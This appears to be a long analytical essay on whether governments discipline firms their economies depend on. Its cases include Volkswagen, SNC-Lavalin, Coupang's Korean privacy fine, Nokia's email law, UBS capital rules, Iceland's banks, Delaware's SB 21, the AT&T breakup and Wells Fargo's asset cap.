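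Most of this gap follows from German law. Germany does not convict companies of crimes, but its prosecutors can impose administrative fines. For failures of supervision like Volkswagen's, the law capped the punitive part of the fine at €5 million. The other €995 million was an estimate of the company's financial gain. The cap applied to every firm, so it isn't evidence that Germany favoured Volkswagen, but it benefited large companies most because a €5 million penalty could ruin a small one.

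German prosecutors were less restrained with individuals. American courts sentenced two Volkswagen employees to prison, one for 40 months and the other for seven years. In 2023 a German court gave the former head of Audi, Volkswagen's luxury brand, a suspended sentence, and in 2025 another court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and sent two of them to prison. Prosecutors also brought the group's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, to trial in 2024, but the trial was halted because of his ill health. The United States had also charged him, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to countries outside the European Union.

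Cummins, an Indiana engine maker, agreed in 2023 to pay a civil penalty of $1.675 billion over the US government's claim that it had put illegal emissions software in about 630,000 pickup trucks. That was more than Volkswagen's civil penalty of $1.45 billion, but Cummins, unlike Volkswagen, faced no criminal charge. Prosecutors may have favoured an American manufacturer. Another possible reason is that Volkswagen employees lied to regulators for more than a year and destroyed documents, which prosecutors treat as separate crimes.

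### Do American cases prompt home prosecutions?

A foreign case could also change how a home state behaves. In *The Long Arm of the Law*, Kaczmarek and Newman (2011) found that the odds of a country enforcing its own foreign bribery laws for the first time were twenty times higher once the United States had prosecuted one of its companies. If a country had a 2% chance of bringing its first case in a given year, multiplying the odds by twenty would raise that chance to about 29%. They argue that an American case alerts companies to the risk, helps local prosecutors obtain money and support, and embarrasses a government that has done nothing.

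Acorn and Allen (2021), in *Transnational Legal Spillover?*, repeated the test with official OECD records for 29 countries from 1999 to 2018. Kaczmarek and Newman had used unofficial reports that ended in 2008. With the same basic design and better data, the estimated effect of an American case fell to about a 4.5-fold increase in the chance of a first home case. When Acorn and Allen also included each country's later cases, an American case multiplied the chance of a first home case by about 2.9 and had no clear effect on later ones, although a government that had changed its attitude should have kept prosecuting.

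Acorn and Allen's main objection was that American and home prosecutors may both be responding to the amount of bribery by a country's companies, which is higher when those companies sell a lot to corrupt governments. Germany and Britain, the examples that inspired the original theory, are both large exporters. When Acorn and Allen controlled for exports to countries with high corruption, the effect on first cases shrank to about 1.6 times and was no longer statistically significant. Exposure to corruption did predict home cases. Their published version (2024) reached the same conclusions.

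American cases may still have an effect. The margin of error around the 1.6 is wide, from roughly 0.5 to 4.6 times, because the sample has few countries and few first cases. It still rules out an effect near twentyfold. The count of prosecutions also leaves out other responses, such as the British Bribery Act of 2010, which followed the BAE scandal. *Cross-border effects of US FCPA enforcement* (2026) finds that American enforcement promotes monitoring in countries with weaker regulation, which could happen without any home prosecution.

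Acorn and Allen's result also affects how to interpret home countries' weak enforcement record under the Convention. A country without bribery cases may be protecting its companies, or its companies may do little business where officials expect bribes. Dependence on the firm is a plausible cause of the lack of cases only in the first situation.

Home states now take part in many of the largest cases. Brewster finds that eight of the ten largest FCPA settlements involved more than one government, with prosecutors sharing evidence and dividing the money. In the 2016 settlement with the Brazilian construction company Odebrecht, Brazil collected $2.08 billion, Switzerland $260 million and the United States $93 million. Brewster argues that foreign governments wanted a say because American prosecutors had so much power over their national champions.

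Joint settlements with foreign prosecutors weaken a home state's reasons for leniency. If a company will have to pay $1 billion to the United States anyway, its home government saves no jobs by refusing to prosecute, and it can keep part of the money by joining in. But a home government that joins the negotiations can also argue for a smaller total. Because the governments negotiate the penalties together, it is harder to compare how severely home and foreign prosecutors punish companies after 2016.

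### SNC-Lavalin and the pressure on a prosecutor

Canada handled its best-known bribery case without an American prosecution. In 2015 police charged SNC-Lavalin, a Montreal engineering company, with paying about C$48 million in bribes to Libyan officials and defrauding Libyan organisations of about C$130 million. A conviction could have barred it from federal contracts for ten years.

After lobbying by SNC-Lavalin, parliament created a Canadian form of deferred prosecution agreement in 2018. Following Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, the law forbids prosecutors to consider the national economic interest when deciding whether to offer one in a foreign bribery case. The director of public prosecutions declined to negotiate an agreement with the company. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and several officials then pressed the attorney general, Jody Wilson-Raybould, to intervene, citing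 the risk to jobs. Wilson-Raybould refused and lost the post in January 2019. That August the federal ethics commissioner found that Trudeau had broken the conflict-of-interest law.

In December 2019 a construction subsidiary pleaded guilty to fraud and agreed to pay C$280 million over five years, and prosecutors dropped the bribery charges. The parent company was not convicted and could still bid for federal work. A jury convicted a former executive, Sami Bebawi, who was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison.

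The World Bank, which had no Canadian jobs to protect, had been less hesitant to cut the company off. In 2013 it barred a major SNC-Lavalin subsidiary from its projects for up to ten years over a bridge in Bangladesh. That was a separate case, but Canadian ministers were trying to avoid the same kind of sanction.

The 9,000 Canadian jobs Trudeau spoke of were about 0.05% of national employment, so the firm's size relative to Canada can't explain the pressure. Its base in Quebec explains more, since Trudeau represented a Montreal district and the province held an election in October 2018. A firm that is a tiny part of the national economy can still influence the national government when it is concentrated in one region.

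### Coupang

Coupang is the dominant online retailer in South Korea, but its headquarters are in Seattle and its shares trade in New York, so its home state is the United States. More than 90% of its sales come from Korea (Lee 2026, *Coupang's Korean dominance*), so the host is, unusually, the state that depends on the firm. Coupang had about 108,000 staff worldwide at the end of 2025. If nine in ten worked in Korea, they numbered about 97,000, well under 1% of the Korean workforce, compared with 165,000 at Samsung Electronics and SK hynix together.

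In November 2025 Coupang disclosed that a former employee had accessed customers' personal data. Investigators later put the number of people affected at about 37.5 million, in a country of some 52 million. They blamed poor control of a digital signing key, which had let the intruder forge the tokens that identify a logged-in user. On 11 June 2026 the Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company a record 624.7 billion won, or $409 million. Lee (2026) reports in *Coupang pledges legal action against record $409 mil. fine* that 423.6 billion was for the breach and 201.1 billion for other violations, including collecting records of users' online activity without permission. The fine equaled 92% of Coupang's operating profit for 2025.

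Korean officials went ahead with a record privacy fine against Coupang despite economic warnings. *Coupang's record privacy fine sparks proportionality debate, investment concerns* (Lee, 2026) quotes a business professor who predicted that the company would cut its investment, which had included more than 6 trillion won in logistics by 2023. The commission also planned to file a criminal complaint accusing Coupang of deleting access logs during the investigation.

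The commission's head said that nationality played no part. The best comparison is SK Telecom, a mobile operator in the SK chaebol, which paid 134.8 billion won after a 2025 breach that affected 23.2 million users. Coupang's fine for its breach was about twice as large per affected user. But Korean law bases these fines on sales, up to a limit of 3%. Coupang's sales averaged roughly 40 trillion won a year from 2023 to 2025 and SK Telecom's about 13 trillion, so each fine was around 1% of the company's average sales. This estimate is rough because the law excludes unrelated sales, but it gives little support to the claim that the commission punished an American company more heavily.

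American officials looked at all of Korea's actions against Coupang, not only this fine. In July, House Judiciary Committee staff reported that 11 Korean agencies had opened up to 40 investigations of the company, which could face about $924 million in fines in 2026, according to 方 (2026), in *Coupang在南韓遭罰逾9億美元 美眾院調查控差別對待*. The committee called the treatment hostile and said that Korean competitors had not faced such penalties. Forty investigations is a large number, but a company that loses the data of most of the adult population attracts attention from many agencies. A fair test of the committee's claim would count the investigations that SK Telecom and other large Korean firms faced after comparable failures.

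In November the Fair Trade Commission, Korea's competition authority, also provisionally fined Coupang 300.8 billion won over pricing rules for restaurants on its food delivery service. EconoTimes' *South Korea Sets Provisional $220.59 Million Fine for Coupang* (2026) reports that the authority provisionally fined Woowa Brothers, a rival delivery company, in the same case. The two fines total 631.9 billion won, so Woowa's was slightly larger. But Woowa has also been foreign-owned since Germany's Delivery Hero bought it in 2021, so this comparison can't show how the authority treats Korean-owned firms.

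The US government defended Coupang unusually strongly. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in June that Korea's actions toward American companies had affected work on a trade agreement. A member of Congress introduced a bill to bar foreign officials who discriminate against American companies from entering the country, citing Coupang as an example. *韓 쿠팡 과징금, 국가 간 약속 어긴 행위* (서, 2026) reports that in late November a White House official said the fine broke a promise between states, while the administration was preparing tariffs over excess production and had named Korean chips and cars.

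The United States does not depend on Coupang for jobs or output, so relative size can't explain why it defends the company. The defence fits the Trump administration's broader opposition to foreign regulation of American technology companies, including European rules on AI. It may also reflect lobbying. In *Coupang uses US lobbying to frame Korean sanctions as discrimination* (Lee 2026), the Korean lawmaker Min Byoung-dug argues that the sanctions concern the company's conduct and that its lobbyists have presented ordinary law enforcement as discrimination.

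So far the American pressure has not visibly reduced any penalty. *FTC unfazed by US pressure over Coupang* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Fair Trade Commission's chairman, Ju Biung-ghi, dismissed the threat of an entry ban. In September the Seoul High Court refused to suspend an inspection of Coupang, even though the dispute was complicating talks over $350 billion of Korean investment in the United States (Lee, 2026, *Coupang dispute raises stakes in Korea's $350 bil. US investment talks*). The provisional fine over food delivery came after these events.

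The Coupang case shows that a host state was free to punish a foreign firm and that the firm's home state tried to shield it, though the evidence for the first is stronger. Korea fined a large employer heavily, and Coupang could hardly threaten to leave a market that brings in nine-tenths of its sales. A chaebol is protected by the importance of its own factories and exports, whereas Coupang's American ties protected it because the US government can threaten the exports of other Korean companies. Punishing Coupang could therefore hurt Samsung and Hyundai.

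Coupang says it will challenge the privacy fine in court. If judges lower it on grounds that would also have helped SK Telecom, the reduction will not be a sign of American influence. If Korean agencies quietly dropped several of the open investigations soon after a trade deal, that would be stronger evidence of it.

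## Small states that depend on one firm or one industry

Korea could fine Coupang heavily without endangering its budget, partly because Korea has many other large companies. Finland, Switzerland, Iceland and the US state of Delaware have each relied far more on one firm or one industry. Their cases are famous because the dependence led to a public fight, so they can't show how often small states give in. Only Iceland's case involves large-scale criminal punishment, while the other three are mainly about the rules that determine what a state can later punish.

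### Finland and Nokia

In 2000 the phone maker Nokia produced 24% of Finland's exports and 3.3% of its GDP, according to *The role of Nokia in the Finnish Economy* (Ali-Yrkkö 2001). *Nokia and Finland in a Sea of Change* (Ali-Yrkkö 2010) used a revised method based on the parent company's accounts, put the GDP share at 4%, and attributed almost half of Finland's 5% growth in 2000 to Nokia. The company also made up 70% of the value of the Helsinki stock exchange, according to the Irish Times article *Finns riding on the shoulders of giant offspring*. Yet its 24,500 Finnish staff were only 1.1% of the country's workers. Suppliers employed another 18,000 to 20,000 people to fill Nokia's orders.

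Finland's dependence on Nokia had shrunk by the time of the dispute over "Lex Nokia". Nokia's share of GDP was 2.6% in 2008 and 1.6% in 2009. The company still paid 9% of Finland's corporate taxes in 2008 and did 37% of the country's research and development.

The dispute began with a suspected leak. According to Fierce Network, the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat reported that Nokia had illegally looked in the private email of an employee it suspected of passing secrets to the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Prosecutors brought no charges because they lacked evidence. The newspaper said Nokia then lobbied to change the law.

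The resulting act lets an employer that suspects a leak see who sent and received an email, when it was sent, and the name and size of any attachment. It does not let the employer read the message, as Nokia stressed in a statement to The Register (2009), so it would not have legalised everything Nokia had allegedly done. It applies to schools and libraries as well as companies. But the deputy head of the National Bureau of Investigation said it would give companies wider powers than the police had, and legal experts thought it violated the constitution.

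Parliament passed the bill in early March 2009 by 96 votes to 56, with 47 members absent or abstaining. Three of the governing parties together held 112 seats, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2009), so at least 16 of their members did not vote for it.

The evidence that Nokia threatened to leave Finland is stronger than rumour but is not proof. Eurofound's *Nokia wins company right to monitor employee emails* (2009) describes a report in Helsingin Sanomat that relied on dozens of unnamed civil servants, politicians and lobbyists. Two people then spoke on the record. Markku Wallin, a former chief of staff at the employment ministry, said that others had justified the law and its urgency by saying that Nokia would otherwise leave. Antti Rinne, a union leader, also described such threats. The employment minister at the time had heard only rumours (Eurofound, *Parliament approves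 controversial Lex Nokia bill* (2009)).

Nokia's chief executive called the claim absurd. Prime Minister Matti Vanhanen said Nokia had not threatened the government, though iTnews' *Nokia denies threatening to leave Finland* reports that he admitted talks with the company about the law.

Both accounts could be true. One of the unnamed officials said the warning came through the Confederation of Finnish Industries, the employers' lobby, and Wallin's talks were also with the lobby. Nokia could therefore deny having threatened anyone even if officials had heard that it might leave.

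The threat was not very credible, because moving a headquarters is a huge expense for a company that wants to look at email logs. After a union confederation objected in 2006, the planned law stalled for more than a year, and Nokia stayed in Finland without it for about three years. Finland did have reason to worry about Nokia's goodwill, because the company's work there was fairly mobile, and hiring engineers abroad is easier than moving a paper mill. Ali-Yrkkö calculated in a 2010 book that final assembly made up only 2.1% of the value of one popular phone, the N95, while Nokia's other contributions, such as design, software and the brand, made up nearly half.

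### Switzerland and UBS

When Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, was close to failure in March 2023, the government arranged for the largest, UBS, to take it over. At the end of 2024 the combined bank had assets of about $1.6 trillion, roughly 1.7 times Swiss GDP. This ratio indicates how large a rescue might be compared with what the country earns in a year. It does not measure UBS's share of the economy, since assets are a stock and GDP is a yearly flow. UBS says it is also Switzerland's third-largest private employer.

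Swiss officials were lenient with Credit Suisse on capital rules, granting relief that made its parent bank look stronger than it was. The supervisor, FINMA, completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank in the decade or so before it collapsed, but FINMA has no power to impose fines. UBS uses this history in its own defence, arguing in *Banking stability in Switzerland* that the old rules would have forced Credit Suisse to change much earlier if officials had applied them consistently.

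The government instead proposed tighter rules in June 2025 on the capital that a Swiss parent bank must hold against the value of its foreign subsidiaries. The safest kind of capital is Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), which consists mainly of shareholders' money and retained profits. Under current law, UBS must cover about 45% of its foreign subsidiaries' value with CET1.

If a foreign unit worth $10 billion loses half its value, the parent's equity falls by $5 billion, but the equity it must hold against the unit falls by only $2.25 billion. The other $2.75 billion comes out of the cushion that protects the Swiss business. If the parent had to cover 100% of the unit's value with CET1, the requirement would also fall by $5 billion, and the Swiss cushion would be unaffected.

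The government wanted full backing. The Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) estimates that this would add about $20 billion to the parent's CET1, but that UBS would have been only about $9 billion short if the rules had applied from 1 January 2026. UBS had put the extra requirement at $23 billion. It objected that loans in Switzerland would become more expensive, that foreign rivals faced much lower requirements and that the country should not write laws for a single company.

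These objections came with talk of moving UBS out of Switzerland. According to Brussels Signal (2025), unnamed insiders told the news site Finews in September 2025 that it was "two minutes to midnight" in the boardroom debate. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, replied that it was not for the government to decide where UBS had its head office and that such threats were not new.

UBS also paid for research, including an economic study of the costs of full backing and a paper on alternatives to equity, but says it did not influence their conclusions. In April 2026 the government dropped or softened related rules on software and deferred tax assets. Most participants in its consultation had opposed those rules, so the concession is not good evidence of UBS's influence.

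The bank came closer to winning in the upper house of parliament, the Council of States. On 1 September 2026 the chamber's economic committee proposed that UBS cover only half of the value of its foreign units with CET1 and the rest with Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which a bank can write off or turn into shares in a crisis. UBS estimated that this would require about $13 billion of extra capital, all of which could be AT1 (WealthBriefing, 2026). UBS's chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, called the use of AT1 "bearable" in Swissinfo's *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote* (2026).

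On 23 September the full chamber rejected the compromise and voted 29 to 16 for 90% backing with CET1 (trend.at, *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, 2026). UBS estimates that it would then need about $16 billion in extra CET1. On 24 November the economic committee of the lower house, the National Council, also backed 90%, by 13 votes to 12 (Colliander, *Bakslag för UBS*, 2026). The full National Council had probably not voted by 5 December, as UBS's running list of its statements on the bill mentioned no such vote. One switched vote would have changed the committee's recommendation, so the full council could still decide differently.

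UBS, whose assets are larger than the Swiss economy, has so far lost the main argument in the Swiss parliament. Bilanz's *Diese Folgen hat der UBS-Entscheid für die Schweiz* (2026) describes the upper house's vote as defiance of the bank's lobbying, but also as a risk to Switzerland's competitiveness.

In principle, UBS's threat to leave is more credible than Nokia's was, because moving could spare it rules that would cost it money every year. But UBS would need another government willing to back a $1.6 trillion bank, and Swiss regulators would still supervise its Swiss business. Foy (2026, *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?*) describes less drastic options, from keeping billions in extra capital to shrinking the bank's foreign operations.

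The threat is also unusual because Switzerland might gain something if UBS left. The country would lose jobs and tax revenue, but it would no longer be responsible for rescuing the whole group. The state rescued UBS in 2008 and carried out another bank rescue in 2023, so members of parliament have reason to fear UBS's failure more than its departure.

### Iceland's three banks

Iceland, a country of some 310,000 people, did not restrain its banks in time. It privatised its main banks between 1998 and 2003. The three largest, Kaupthing, Landsbanki and Glitnir, then borrowed abroad and bought foreign businesses, and their assets grew from less than twice Iceland's GDP in 2003 to about nine times GDP at the end of 2007.

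The state mostly gave the banks the freedom they wanted to keep growing. The coalition that took office in 2007 made further growth of the financial sector one of its aims. The supervisor was small and inexperienced. In May 2008, five months before the collapse, it allowed Landsbanki to start collecting savings in the Netherlands through its online Icesave accounts, which already had some 300,000 customers in Britain.

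A commission set up by parliament reported in April 2010 that the authorities would have had to act in 2006 at the latest to prevent the collapse without a severe loss in the value of the banks' assets. It found that three former ministers, the three governors of the central bank and the head of the financial supervisor had been negligent.

In late 2006, days before a cap of 300,000 krónur on political donations took effect, Iceland's Independence Party received 25 million krónur from Landsbanki and 30 million from FL Group, a large shareholder in Glitnir. When the donations became public in 2009, the party promised to return the money. It is not known whether the donations changed any decision, and the government may have been proud enough of the banks to leave them alone anyway.

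When Iceland's banks could no longer borrow in autumn 2008, the government tried to save them by agreeing to buy 75% of Glitnir for €600 million, and the central bank lent Kaupthing €500 million. Both measures failed within days because the banks owed far more foreign currency than the central bank had, and it could not print euros. Under an emergency law of 6 October, the financial supervisor took control of the banks and moved their domestic deposits and loans into new state-owned banks. Foreign creditors took most of the losses.

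Punishment began only then. Parliament created a special prosecutor's office, and the government appointed Ólafur Hauksson, a small-town police chief, to lead it after nobody had applied in the first round. The office grew from a handful of staff to more than 100.

The best-known prosecution after Iceland's 2008 banking collapse concerned Kaupthing, a bank that announced in September 2008 that a Qatari sheikh was buying 5% of its shares but did not disclose that it was financing the purchase itself. In February 2015 the Supreme Court upheld convictions for market manipulation and breach of trust, sentencing the chief executive, Hreiðar Már Sigurðsson, to five and a half years in prison and the chairman to four. By early 2018, courts had convicted some three dozen people in cases linked to the collapse.

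These sentences were harsher than those of the Korean chairmen, but they too became shorter in practice. Parliament extended the use of electronic tags in 2016, and several of the Kaupthing defendants left prison after about a year. A special court tried Geir Haarde, the prime minister during the collapse, in 2012. It convicted him on one charge, failing to hold cabinet meetings on the crisis, and imposed no penalty.

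It is unclear whether Iceland could have punished its bankers if the banks had survived, but a case from before the crisis suggests that it was not powerless against big business. Police raided Baugur, the country's dominant retail group, in 2002, and prosecutors charged its head, Jón Ásgeir Jóhannesson, in 2005. The courts threw out most of the charges, and the case ended in 2008 with a three-month suspended sentence. Baugur's supporters said that the prosecution was political.

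The failure of the banks removed several obstacles to prosecution. The new banks had other managers, so imprisoning the old ones would not cause job losses or frighten depositors. The state controlled the supervisor's files and the failed banks' records, and the law creating the commission exempted its work from bank secrecy. Public anger made leniency politically risky. Ireland followed a similar path. It nationalised Anglo Irish Bank in 2009, and in 2018 a court sentenced the bank's former chief executive to six years in prison.

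The banks' failure also led to some of the crimes. Kaupthing's managers hid the financing of the share purchase because the bank was in trouble, and they would have had less reason to in a healthy bank. Fewer such offences might have taken place in surviving banks, so we can't assume that the same ones would have gone unpunished. Still, prosecutions on this scale probably depended on the collapse, because Iceland had neither the investigators nor the political will for them beforehand.

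In a country this small, dependence on the banks also affected the trials. Several judges had lost money on bank shares. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights found that one Landsbanki executive had been denied an impartial court because a Supreme Court judge had owned a substantial amount of the bank's stock.

### Delaware's company law

Delaware depends on companies that mostly do no business there. An American company can register in any state, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders. About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are registered in Delaware, partly because of its specialist judges, but few have their headquarters or workers there.

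Delaware's annual franchise tax on corporations raised about $1.3 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. Filing fees and taxes on other kinds of registered businesses brought the total to about $1.9 billion, roughly 30% of the state's general revenue. That is about $1,800 for each of its million residents, in a state with no sales tax.

No single company matters much to this income, because the franchise tax is capped at $250,000 a year for the largest listed corporations. Delaware would lose 1% of its revenue only if 240 companies paying the maximum left. But a few famous departures could persuade thousands of smaller companies, and the lawyers who advise new ones, to choose another state.

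The famous departures from Delaware began after a court there disciplined a powerful executive. In January 2024 the state's Court of Chancery cancelled a pay package worth up to $55.8 billion that the carmaker Tesla had given its chief executive, Elon Musk, in 2018. The judge, Kathaleen McCormick, found that Musk had controlled the process even though he held only about 22% of the shares, and that Tesla had not shown that the price was fair. Musk told other founders not to register companies in Delaware, and Tesla's shareholders voted that June to move to Texas. Musk's rocket company SpaceX had already moved there, and the file-storage company Dropbox later left for Nevada. At the end of January 2025 the press reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, was also considering a move.

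Less than three weeks later, legislators introduced Senate Bill 21. It passed the state senate unanimously and the house by 32 votes to 7, and Governor Matt Meyer signed it on 25 March 2025. The bill makes three important changes:

- A shareholder with less than a third of the votes can no longer count as controlling the company. Under this definition, Musk would not have controlled Tesla.
- When a controlling shareholder does a deal with the company, approval by either independent directors or the other shareholders is now usually enough to protect it from challenge in court. The state's Supreme Court had confirmed in 2024 that full protection required both. Buying out all the other shareholders still does.
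- Shareholders who suspect wrongdoing have a right to see fewer internal documents.

The law also covers past conduct, except where someone had sued by 17 February 2025. It deals with the same kind of self-dealing that Korean prosecutors charge as breach of trust, but Delaware punishes it mainly through shareholder lawsuits, so weakening those suits reduces discipline.

The evidence of influence is stronger in Delaware than in Finland. Supporters of the bill spoke openly about the need to keep companies registered in the state, and the timing is hard to explain otherwise. Lawyers with corporate clients helped draft the bill, and it did not start with the state bar's committee on company law, where such changes normally begin.

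The law's supporters also defended it on the merits, saying that recent rulings had made it hard for boards to know which deals were safe and that the law restored balance. Critics, including institutional investors and law professors, replied that it protected billionaires from ordinary shareholders.

Delaware's judges were less responsive than its legislators. In December 2024, after Tesla had left and its shareholders had voted for the pay package again, McCormick refused to reinstate it. The Delaware Supreme Court restored it a year later, reasoning that cancelling it had left Musk unpaid for six years of work.

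The threat to leave was the most credible of the four because a company can move its registration with a shareholder vote and some paperwork. Companies kept leaving after the new law passed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced a move to Nevada in July 2025, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced one to Texas that November.

### What the states stood to lose

The table compares the four cases while the firms were still in business.

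| State | Possible loss if the firms left | What leaving required | What the firms obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2006–09 | Research jobs and up to 9% of corporate tax | Moving a headquarters and perhaps thousands of engineers | The email law, after about three years |
| Switzerland, 2025–26 | Jobs, tax and lending, but also less risk of a rescue | Another state willing to stand behind the bank | So far, 90% backing instead of 100%, and softer rules on other assets |
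| Iceland, before 2008 | Much of the country's recent growth | Moving a bank's legal seat and finding a new supervisor | Light supervision |
| Delaware, 2025 | Up to 30% of state revenue, if many left | A shareholder vote and a filing | Weaker limits on controlling shareholders |

The size of the possible loss doesn't predict the outcome well. Switzerland has more to fear from UBS than Finland had from Nokia in 2009, yet the Swiss parliament has been tougher. How easily a firm can leave is a somewhat better predictor, since firms could leave Delaware most easily and Delaware gave way fastest. But Finland passed its law although Nokia was unlikely to leave, and Iceland's banks got what they wanted mainly because politicians shared their ambitions.

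Who bears the burden of a concession may matter as much. Delaware's law makes it harder for shareholders to sue, and nearly all of them live in other states and cannot vote in Delaware. Finland's law reduced employees' privacy at no cost to the treasury. In Switzerland, a weak rule could leave taxpayers, who remember two bank rescues, to cover the losses of UBS's foreign units. Iceland's voters might have weighed the same risk in 2006 if they had known that their state was backing banks it could not save.

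## Cases in which a state disciplined a dominant firm

Iceland punished its bankers after their banks failed. Punishing a firm that is still running is harder, because its workers and customers have something to lose. The United States has nevertheless imposed heavy sanctions on AT&T, Wells Fargo and TD Bank while they were solvent, and China did the same to the online retailer Alibaba and its financial affiliate, Ant Group. South Korea's treatment of the Daewoo group is closer to Iceland's case, since Daewoo could no longer pay its debts when the government stopped supporting it.

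| Firm | State that disciplined it | Weight in that state |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | United States (home) | Revenue of 1.7% of GDP and 1.1% of the workforce in 1974 |
| Wells Fargo | United States (home) | Assets of $1.95 trillion in 2017, about 10% of GDP, but under 0.2% of jobs |
| TD Bank | United States (host) | American assets of $434 billion in 2024, about 1.5% of GDP |
| Daewoo | South Korea (home) | Debts of over $80 billion in 1999, about a sixth of GDP |
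| Alibaba | China (home) | Revenue of about 0.7% of GDP in the year to March 2021 |

These measures are not comparable. AT&T's revenue is probably close to its output, because a telephone company buys few materials. Measured by output, each of the four solvent firms made up less than 2% of the economy of the state that disciplined it.

### The break-up of AT&T

AT&T ran most of the American telephone network through the Bell System. Its local companies provided more than 85% of local service, its long-distance division had 85% of the long-distance market, and its manufacturing company, Western Electric, had 82% of the market for telephone equipment. AT&T's revenue was larger relative to American GDP than Apple's or Alphabet's was in 2020 (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022, *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*). Rivals that wanted to sell phones or long-distance calls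 needed a connection to AT&T's local lines, which AT&T could refuse or overcharge for.

The Justice Department had first sued in 1949, hoping to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated telephone companies, told the department that it saw no need for this, and in 1956 the department settled. AT&T agreed to license its patents and to stay out of other businesses, such as computers, but it kept Western Electric. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, the settlement drew heavy criticism, and hearings in Congress damaged the department's reputation.

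By 1974 the FCC had allowed customers to connect other makers' phones to AT&T's network and had let a small company, MCI, sell private long-distance lines. Both kinds of competitor complained that AT&T was obstructing them. William Saxbe, who became attorney general during the Watergate scandal, wanted to restore public confidence in the Justice Department and sued AT&T that November.

The most serious resistance came from inside the government. Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, days after the trial began, and many of his senior officials opposed the case. The Defense Department warned in a paper that a break-up would threaten the country's defence communications. Commerce Department officials thought the United States needed an intact AT&T to compete with Japan. A task force from several departments recommended that Reagan order the case dropped.

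William Baxter, a former law professor who ran the department's Antitrust Division, had to decide whether to continue the case against AT&T. He wanted to continue because AT&T could use steady profits from regulated local service to undercut rivals in other markets. The attorney general, William French Smith, backed him, mainly to stop other departments from intruding on his own. In September the judge, Harold Greene, refused to dismiss the case and wrote that the evidence so far showed AT&T had broken the antitrust laws "in a number of ways over a lengthy period of time". AT&T settled in January 1982.

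On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up 22 local telephone companies, which held about three-quarters of the Bell System's assets and were regrouped into seven regional firms. It kept Western Electric, its long-distance business and Bell Laboratories, and gained permission to sell computers. Most of the press called this a victory for AT&T, because the local companies were its least profitable part. It is therefore debatable whether AT&T would have preferred to obey the law. But the break-up could work without deterring AT&T, because a company without local lines could no longer use them to block its rivals.

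Local callers bore much of the cost, because their rates rose when long-distance profits stopped subsidizing them. Customers also reported being less satisfied with the service. Most of the 636,000 people who left AT&T's payroll kept doing the same work for the regional companies, so few jobs were at risk on the day of the breakup. The regional companies needed Greene's permission for each new type of service, and a former industry insider quoted in RCR Wireless' *Breaking Ma Bell* called it peculiar to have "one judge running the industry".

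The conduct at the centre of the case changed quickly. The local companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58% in 1986. The number of American firms making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

Watzinger and Schnitzer also tested the fear that a break-up would ruin Bell Laboratories, which had invented the transistor. They compared patents in the technologies Bell worked on with patents in similar technologies where it was not active. After the break-up, patents in Bell's fields rose by 19% relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 31%. Bell's own patents fell by about 24%, but its number of important patents held up, and increases at other companies more than offset the fall. The growth of computer networks in the 1980s may have favoured Bell's fields over the comparison fields, so the break-up may not explain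 the whole increase. Still, the results do not support the warning that a break-up would destroy American leadership in the industry.

The industry later consolidated again. One of the regional companies, SBC, bought AT&T in 2005 for $16 billion and took its name.

### A limit on growth at Wells Fargo

Between 2002 and 2016, Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts customers had not asked for, to meet sales targets. The harshest sanction came on 2 February 2018, when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, ordered the bank not to grow beyond its total assets at the end of 2017 until it had improved its governance and controls. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) explains that the bank could continue to accept deposits and make loans. The bank also agreed to replace four directors.

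The cap seemed mild at first. Wells Fargo expected it to reduce that year's profit by $300 million to $400 million (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*). Executives thought they could finish the repairs in about a year, but the cap lasted more than seven. *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* (Levitt) puts the missed profits at roughly $36 billion, or about $5 billion a year. That estimate assumes that Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown as fast as its main rivals, a generous assumption for a bank in the middle of a scandal. Even half that amount would be more than ten times the $1.7 billion penalty that the CFPB, the federal consumer regulator, imposed in 2022.

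Most of the business Wells Fargo gave up went to other banks. In the first quarter of the asset cap, it cut deposits from financial institutions by $15 billion (*Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*). Siddharth Vij, a finance scholar quoted in *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* (Muccigrosso, 2025), found that the cap led the bank to lose deposits equal to 2.2% of the American total. The bank gave up large corporate deposits, many of them to regional banks, and kept household deposits.

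The cap did prevent some of Wells Fargo's small-business customers from getting emergency loans during the pandemic. The government distributed these loans through banks in April 2020, and Wells Fargo calculated that it could lend only $10 billion before it hit the limit. The Federal Reserve (2020) then stopped counting the loans towards the cap, on condition that the bank passed its benefits from the programme to the Treasury or to approved charities. This came too late for many customers, as Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million in loans when the programme's first $349 billion ran out days later. Still, the regulator could amend the cap without ending it, whereas nobody can suspend part of a criminal conviction for a few months.

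A cap on a bank's growth partly avoids the ceiling on sanctions. Unlike a multibillion-dollar fine, it does not reduce the capital that protects depositors. The bank does not have to close existing branches, and officials do not have to announce a frightening sum in advance, because the cost accumulates until the bank fixes its problems.

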